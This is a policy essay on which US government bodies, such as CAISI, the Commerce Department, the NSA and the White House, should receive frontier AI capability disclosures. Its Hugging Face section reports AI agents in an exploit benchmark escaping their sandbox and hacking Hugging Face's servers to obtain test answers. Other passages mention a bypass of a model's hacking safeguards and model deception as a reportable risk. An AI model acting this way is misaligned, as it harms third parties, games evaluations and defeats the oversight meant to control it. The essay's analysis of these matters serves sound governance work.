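# Which Parts of Government Should Receive Frontier AI Capability Disclosures

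## What companies disclose and who in government can receive it

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Its developer usually learns what it can do before anyone else, and developers increasingly share some of that knowledge with governments. Capability disclosure is anything a developer gives a government to show what a model can do, including test results, incident reports and access to the model itself.

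People disagree about which part of government should receive disclosures first, especially in the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that Congress had passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents or who should investigate them. People in the industry said the White House's new voluntary framework still did not settle who would review their models. The Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Office of the National Cyber Director all have some part in overseeing AI, according to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* for CNN.

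*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) outlined a system in which developers would report safety-critical information to government and to one another, with outside experts advising both. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a single coordinator, preferably inside the US government, that would take reports from anyone who found a dangerous capability, sort them, and pass the serious ones to whichever agency could act on them. The design borrows from computer security, where people who find software flaws report them privately so that someone can fix them before attackers learn of them.

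Yet interviews with 66 experts produced no obvious place for this office. The proposal listed four candidates. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, already received such reports. The US AI Safety Institute had the expertise, and companies might talk to it more freely because it did not regulate them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defense, knew how to distribute warnings. An office in the Energy Department had ties to the nuclear weapons establishment. In the same month, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) favored the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a voluntary incident-reporting hub, largely because it works closely with companies and has no enforcement role.

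None of these candidates was an intelligence agency. Two years later, Executive Order 14409 gave a central role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency.

### Kinds of disclosure

The simplest disclosure is a test result showing that a developer's model can do something dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that one of them had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. If the test was sound, such a result shows that a capability exists but reveals little about how to reproduce it. It is less clear which capabilities are dangerous enough to report.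 *Coordinated Disclosure* reports that many of the experts it drew on thought the existing definitions too vague. Companies worried about liability might then send the recipient too many reports, while others might send none because they doubt that legal protections cover them.

An incident report describes something that has already happened, and it can contain very little detail. California's statute, in the text Counsel Stack reproduces, requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, meaning use of the model inside the company before or without public release.

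Developers are likely to run their strongest models in-house first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. California therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers submit it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The risks it must address include a model getting around the company's own oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful information into four categories: the model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safety measures around it, and the company's governance of it.

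Some technical findings are dangerous in themselves. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. A working method is more dangerous than the news that a model can weaken a cipher, because an attacker can use it, so every extra reader adds risk. Anthropic handled an attack it found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, differently. It told the designers first, briefed government and industry, and then published, according to CyberScoop.

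Access to the model lets the recipient look for things the developer never tested, but "access" can mean several things. Defense One (2026) pointed out in August that for the NSA it could mean using a model through a company-run service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. The Federation of American Scientists explains that under Executive Order 14409, participating developers make certain models available for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. Access for testing is hard to separate from access for use, because an agency that can test a model's hacking skill can also use that skill unless the terms forbid it.

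### An incident report in practice: Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability and confined them to a test environment without direct internet access. The models, which were working as agents that carried out long series of actions on their own, broke out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21.

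OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its staff found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

Officials learned of the breach by several routes. Hugging Face said it had reported the breach to law enforcement, while the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had contacted it. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after the FBI knew of the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A White House official told Rozen of Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing by July 23. The leaders of the House subcommittee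 on cybersecurity were still asking for one on July 31. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, takes its facts from OpenAI's public statement and press reports.

OpenAI may have had no duty under state law to tell anyone. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical terms, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how badly that definition fits this case. Three of its four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all, and the condition about catastrophic risk looks even harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena seem right to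 object that a company must settle these questions before it has to report, even though the report is supposed to help settle them.

### What a government can do with a disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure* contains a long table of possible government responses, and 2026 has supplied real cases of several.

A government can test a developer's claim about a model's ability by running its own evaluation or by checking whether rival models have the same ability. This is the main work of safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models but usually cannot compel developers to do anything. Examples include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute.

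The government can use a company's disclosure to warn defenders, evidently without making the finding public. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced on December 2, 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. In accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks which encryption methods to remove, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

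The government can restrict a model. Gold reported that in 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, over concerns that users could bypass the safeguards. Legislatures can also pass laws, but they need specifics to do so. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that fear of frontier models gave him too little to legislate on, and that he would need to know what threat or harm a law was meant to stop.

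The NSA can also use the capability itself. It was already testing Mythos in May 2026, when Representative Jim Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One (2026). *Coordinated Disclosure* observes that the skill of finding unknown flaws is equally useful to attackers and to people fixing the flaws. An agency that hopes to exploit a flaw therefore has a reason not to warn defenders, who would fix it.

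Defenders need time to do all of this, and they have it only while adversaries either do not know the capability exists or cannot obtain a model that has it. This is the argument for telling a government early and, at first, privately.

### The recipients and four questions about them

The recipient is the body to which a company first sends a disclosure. The candidates fall into five kinds.

| Recipient | In the United States | Elsewhere | Main use of a disclosure |
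|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian testing institute | CAISI | Britain's AI Security Institute | Tests the claim, advises others |
| Regulator | Export-control officials in Commerce; Cal OES in California | The EU's AI Office | Collects required reports; some can restrict models |
| Intelligence or defense agency | NSA | Britain's GCHQ | Tests against secret systems, warns, uses the capability |
| Head of government's office | White House | Prime minister's office | Directs the other agencies |
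| Legislature | Congress, state legislatures | National parliaments | Makes law, questions officials |

These categories fit the agencies only roughly. Cal OES is an emergency-services office, grouped with the regulators only because the law requires companies to report to it, and the Commerce Department appears twice.

A recipient needs knowledge of both AI and the threat to understand the information, and few offices have both. *Coordinated Disclosure* noted that existing government hotlines generally did not have AI experts answering them. But security agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that no company has. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Gold the example of checking whether a model knows, and might leak, classified information.

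What the recipient may do with the information also matters. Croxton and colleagues wanted a body without enforcement powers so that companies would come forward. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports could sit in a state agency with limited authority, so that society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. Both arguments have force, because companies will probably tell more to a recipient with few powers, but that recipient will be less able to act on what it learns.

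Another consideration is who else will learn of the disclosure, whether other agencies, legislators, allies or the public. Classification, the legal marking of information as secret, can limit this sharing. Ordinary statutes can too, since some state laws restrict what officials may pass on from companies' internal-use assessments. Orders from superiors can have the same effect. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings.

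Legislators can hold the recipient to account by summoning officials and cutting budgets, courts by overruling decisions, and journalists by exposing mistakes, but only if they find out what the recipient has done. Accountability is also easier when more than one person makes the decision. The Federation of American Scientists points out, however, that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard for designating a model and decides which models meet it.

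### Why the first recipient matters

The first person or agency to receive a disclosure has a large say in who hears about it next. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. No agency has publicly confirmed this or named the systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If Warner's account is right, the information went from the director to him and then to the public. It gave engineers running similar civilian networks a reason to worry but almost no information about what to fix.

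The first recipient also tends to define the problem by its own mission. A testing institute would see a model that finds software flaws as something to measure, while CISA would see a list of systems to patch. The NSA would see both a threat and a tool, and Himes's remark about hacking tools already reflects mainly the second view. *Coordinated Disclosure* had a related difficulty matching reports to existing agencies. Some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own, fell outside every agency's field, and the proposal could only leave them with the coordinator until a more suitable recipient was found.

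The choice of recipient matters less when a company tells several agencies at once, and the 2024 proposal left companies free to call contacts besides the coordinator. It also matters much less when the company publishes. After OpenAI's post of July 21, a House subcommittee, the California Assembly and many outside researchers were all working from the same account, and Arnold and Llerena call the outsiders' analysis invaluable. The choice matters most when no one intends to publish. The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses decided what to reveal, and when, in private consultation with the government, so the officials in those talks helped decide what Congress, allied governments and everyone who relies on encryption would learn.

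## The Commerce Department and its testing centre

The US government first tried to compel capability disclosures through the Commerce Department. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined this as a large general-purpose model that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its public version had safeguards against such uses.

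### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

Companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behavior. NIST, part of Commerce, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report whatever their own tests had found about biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and models' ability to copy themselves.

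Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. The reporting threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster would take between 11 and 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

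Computing power is a crude measure of what a model can do. The much lower threshold for biology suggests that the drafters knew a small specialized model could also be dangerous. But a company knows before training starts how much computing power it plans to use, so the government could learn of a model months before anyone could test it. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 offers access only shortly before release.

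The reports went to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, and proposed a permanent rule in September (Federal Register, 2024). Under the rule, companies would email the bureau every quarter about any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and that the work would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The bureau also added a catch-all topic covering any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. It attributed this topic to the executive order, but the order's list does not include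 it.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense. The bureau therefore had to present AI safety as a question of military supply. It argued that makers of weapons and surveillance equipment would build frontier models into their products, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough, and whether to encourage the development of more. Dangerous capabilities came last in this reasoning, as something the defense industry should prepare for in case adversaries used them. An official reading a bioweapons test result under that mandate might ask different questions from a public-health official or an AI researcher.

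The same act forbids publishing the information in the reports unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense, so the public would normally not have seen it. The bureau would have had strong powers to ask questions, but the rule gave it no access to the models themselves.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The reporting rule was still a proposal. The bureau had relied on powers that an older order, 13603, delegated to Commerce, so the revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the act. A later president could give the same instruction, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

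### The 2024 memorandum and its division of labor

While the bureau was collecting reports, another part of Commerce, the AI Safety Institute, was learning to test models. The institute was set up inside NIST after the 2023 order. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, the White House (2024) made it the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. In a companion text, the White House stressed that the institute was staffed by technical experts who understood the technology.

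The institute was to lead the unclassified tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether a model could speed up offensive hacking. The Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, would test for nuclear and radiological risks and lead all nuclear risk assessments, classified or not.

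Under the memorandum, any agency that tested a model had to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing. If the institute or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending a remedy. The institute would report its findings to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year.

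This was a reasonable answer to the problem that no single office understands both AI and every threat. A company could deal with one civilian office, and the weapons agencies could keep their secrets. But the plan had important limits. Within 180 days, the institute was supposed to test at least two frontier models before their release, but only "subject to private sector cooperation." Protections for classified information overrode the 30-day rule, so an NSA result might have reached the institute only in outline, or only through staff with clearances.

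The memorandum also kept the institute out of decisions about whether the government should use a model for national security, leaving each agency to evaluate the models it was considering. The NSA could therefore share its assessment of a model's dangers with the institute but withhold its assessment of the same model's usefulness as a tool. Weapons tests raised a related difficulty, so the memorandum called for safeguards to ensure that nobody would mistake classified chemical and biological evaluations for an offensive weapons program.

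### Voluntary agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

The institute had obtained its first models through agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, two months before the memorandum. These memoranda of understanding gave it access to major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the memoranda of understanding are not legally binding. Either company could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

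In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired, to bring in knowledge it lacked. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-team exercises. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

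The Trump administration kept the office but changed its stated purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation," as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By October 2026 the office had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains more familiar.

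Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* found that CAISI had continued to test models, though many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. CAISI also published some results, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks, in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics, and on its own test, PortBench, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. PortBench measures how well a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language.

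On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of what CAISI receives. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which help testers because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

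The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part. A company that gave CAISI a model might therefore also be giving it to NSA staff, though a civilian office ran the arrangements. The administration did not disclose the detailed terms, so outsiders do not know how long before release a company must provide a model, what other agencies may do with it during a test, or what happens if a result alarms the testers.

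### CAISI in 2026

The May announcement came weeks after a dispute over who should run the center. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Reports differ on how this happened. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being hired. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House had removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. Anthropic was refusing at the time to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Either way, CAISI lost a director with experience at two frontier developers before any work could begin.

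On May 11 the link to the May announcement led to an error page, and later to CAISI's own website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI staff were told to take the page down but were not given a reason. Gold later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Both accounts could be true if only the center's leaders were told the reason.

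The conflict was perhaps less obvious than this explanation implies. A draft of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate, according to The Next Web. But Trump called off the signing at the last minute on May 21, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, gave prominent roles to the treasury secretary and the director of the NSA. Some officials thought it gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized Wall Street Journal reporting.

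A week after the signing, the Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government put the order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The instruction came amid worries that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those worries are a fair reason to withhold some test results, but not all of them, since a report can give a model's overall score without the methods or prompts that produced it. CAISI was to continue its evaluations internally and keep working with other agencies.

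Gold reported a broader restriction. After the deletion in May, the White House told CAISI to step back and stop communicating with the public, and barred it even from meeting with other agencies. If the ban covered all meetings, CAISI could hardly have continued to chair TRAINS, whose members come from other agencies. Gold also described the NSA as already working with CAISI. The ban most likely covered policy meetings, where officials decide what to do about a model, but not technical cooperation. That would still be a serious loss, because the people who had tested the models would not be there to explain the results.

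Members of Congress began sending questions to different officials. Senator Budd's office addressed its letter about the halted reports to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director. Fall had left after about three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to CyberScoop for *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. CAISI formally answered to Lutnick, but many of its important instructions seem to have come from the White House.

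In October the administration moved to bring the formal arrangement closer to how things worked in practice. A White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two to co-manage the center about six months earlier, according to the same report, which Reuters summarized in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

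In early November, the arrangement was less definite than this plan. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The center remained part of Commerce, with the head of NIST as its acting director. It had stopped publishing reports five months earlier, in what officials described as a pause, and had not resumed. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

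### Money and staff

News organizations give different but compatible figures for CAISI's budget. The Associated Press put it at $10 million a year, Gold at less than $15 million, and Transformer at about $15 million. According to Transformer, Congress appropriated $10 million, and the center also received a $10 million loan over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Adding half the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million for 2026. The Associated Press evidently counted only the appropriation, and Gold's figure works as a rounded upper limit.

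The comparisons with Britain support this reading. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, and Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. Both probably assumed a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, with the Associated Press using $10 million for CAISI and Transformer using $15 million. The $10 million appropriation is the better guide to CAISI's future budget, because the loan covers only two years.

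According to Gold, CAISI has roughly 30 staff. A budget of $15 million, about half a million dollars per person, has to cover computing and equipment as well as salaries. Frontier developers can pay researchers far more than a government office can. An AI policy expert close to the administration's discussions told Gold that the director needed to be technical, politically astute and well known enough to attract other experts, and that "you have to be a missionary" to take the job.

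### The case for a civilian testing office

CAISI's supporters start from its expertise. Transformer reported in the summer that many people thought it had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. By the time Gold wrote about the center later in the year, Christiano was its former senior technical adviser. The ABC News story mentions other departures. In an office of 30 people, a few such losses could remove much of the expertise that makes CAISI worth disclosing to.

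Five leading American developers have also voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Much of the industry regards it as the natural point of contact for AI companies, according to Gold, and OpenAI has publicly asked the government to strengthen it. This is good evidence that CAISI can obtain sensitive information, but weaker evidence that it should be the main recipient, because companies have an obvious reason to prefer a reviewer that cannot stop a release.

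Another advantage is that a civilian office can work largely in the open. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI has never had the power to impose standards, but it could publish results that state officials, outside researchers and companies buying AI systems could read without security clearances. Some of Gold's sources opposed routing tests through the NSA partly because that agency's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

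The events of June weaken this argument but do not refute it. CAISI's reports stopped because White House officials gave an instruction, without any new law or any announcement that the results were classified. Openness was a policy of the centre and its superiors, who could reverse it in a day. But they could restore it just as easily, whereas publishing results that an intelligence agency has classified usually requires a formal decision to release them.

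### The case against

The most serious objection is that CAISI has no legal authority. It cannot make companies hand over a model, delay a release or fix the problems it finds, and no other part of the government has to take its advice. The dispute over Mythos and Fable illustrates the problem. CAISI's own department formally issued the export-control order, Fall received a briefing on the technical details, and CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Yet Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

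This case also suggests that putting the testers in the same department as an official who can act is not enough. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model and CAISI could test it, but no rule required the bureau to wait for a test or to explain why it had disregarded one. A legal duty to consider CAISI's findings might have made more difference than moving an office.

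Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT 5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that were left out, since the companies choose what to include and some of CAISI's work may have been classified or subject to the White House's limits on public communication. The comparison is therefore better evidence of CAISI's low visibility than of poor testing.

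CAISI is also easy to push aside because no statute sets out its duties. In a little over a year, officials renamed it twice, replaced a director within days, deleted its main announcement and stopped its reports, all without a vote in Congress. Its role as the companies' main contact came from a 2024 presidential memorandum and, in the May 2026 announcement, rested on a designation by the commerce secretary. Legislators have proposed bills that would write the center's role into law, and some have discussed moving it to another department.

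The case for a move rests partly on Commerce's mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity," which could conflict with a safety office's duty to report that a profitable product is dangerous. Lutnick's description of CAISI as a body that would enhance American innovation gives this worry some support, but the events of 2026 give it only weak support. The White House applied the pressure to stop publishing, and Commerce itself issued the most severe restriction that any AI company faced that year. There is no public evidence that the department suppressed a test result to protect a company's sales. CAISI's lack of power explains more of what happened to it than the department's commercial purpose does.

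### Moving closer to the White House

Some people think the October plan could help CAISI. ABC News carried the argument that CAISI's leaders might gain more prominence, and perhaps more money, by working near the president's advisers. The plan would address a problem from the Mythos dispute, when CAISI had people who understood the model but the people with influence were elsewhere. A testing office that reports directly to the people with influence has a better chance of correcting a technical mistake before it becomes policy.

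It is harder to assess whether the centre would get more money. The White House can request a larger budget and find temporary funds, but Congress decides the appropriation. Senior backing would probably help such a request, but it might also make legislators less willing to fund an office whose findings they cannot see.

Critics told the Associated Press that closer White House control could politicize decisions affecting cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Nobody has produced evidence that officials have changed a CAISI result. But Cairncross, one of the two officials CAISI's senior staff would report to, was among those who told the center to stop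 publishing. The president's advisers might receive CAISI's findings sooner under the new arrangement, but Congress and the public would depend on those advisers to learn the results.

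## The White House and its task force

The president's advisers and cabinet were deciding what to do about the most capable models months before the October plan to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House. They usually had some technical evidence, but its influence varied a good deal from case to case.

### Mythos reaches the White House

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it was fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk," which Anthropic called retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on certain military uses of its models. In March, a federal judge had blocked parts of the designation, as well as an order to end all government use of Anthropic's products, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Despite the dispute, the Treasury was seeking Mythos to look for flaws in its own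 systems, and CISA and parts of the intelligence community were already testing it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

On April 17 the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and was seeking wider access to Mythos at the time. The administration was simultaneously dealing with Anthropic over a dangerous capability, a lawsuit and its own wish to use the product, whereas a testing institute would have had to consider only the capability.

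Bessent became one of the most important recipients of AI disclosures, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. Semafor reported that he called in bank chief executives to discuss the risks from Mythos. His worries about the financial sector helped persuade Wiles to reopen contact with Anthropic. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios) reported, citing people familiar with the administration, that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted Bessent.

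Bessent's involvement led to a quarrel with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Bessent thought the government was responding to Mythos too slowly, and the two disagreed over who was responsible for what, according to E&E News. By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, told Axios that the two were working closely together.

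Both men had a reasonable claim. The Treasury knows how to reach banks quickly, and a model that can break into banks plainly concerns it. But that doesn't make it especially able to judge whether a model's safeguards work. Anthropic, meanwhile, had to deal with many offices. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the Treasury, Commerce, Cairncross's office, the White House science office and several national security agencies as the company's contacts over ten weeks.

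### The signing that Trump called off

In May, the White House called off the signing of an executive order meant to set up a regular process. On May 20, it had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the decision partly to David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI and crypto czar, who called the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead.

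Under the draft order, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and could offer the government access before release, but it did not have to do either. One clause expressly ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing. The draft also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for finding and fixing software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein could not see why the Treasury should run it instead of CISA or NIST, and suggested that Bessent's large role in AI policy might explain the choice.

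Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that the draft order had drawbacks. It allowed up to 90 days for review before release, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. Officials who helped choose the "trusted partners" for early access could also favor some companies over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks. They argued that without the order, the government would still seek access to models, but through back channels and on terms it set case by case.

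Trump signed a version of the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, with a review window of up to 30 days. The delay probably did little harm, since agencies had until August to design the process and the next crisis came ten days after the signing. It is more troubling that one call from someone outside the formal process could stop a policy that several departments had negotiated for weeks.

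### Mythos and Fable go offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking requests and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organizations for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

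The decision to restrict the models followed a different disclosure, from Amazon, which was a major investor in Anthropic but had not developed the models. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, with a report on how its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Bessent was its point of contact. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

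Anthropic and the White House then held a series of calls on Friday. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same things, but officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. An earlier report by Fortune (2026) gives the administration's side. Sacks said Amodei had refused officials' requests and that they imposed export controls reluctantly. Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

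The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., less than a day after Amazon's call. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Export-control law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The Decoder reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the shutdown was complete by 10 p.m. The order also affected the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos.

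Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company later tested the findings in Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said Amazon had flagged a technique that defenders use.

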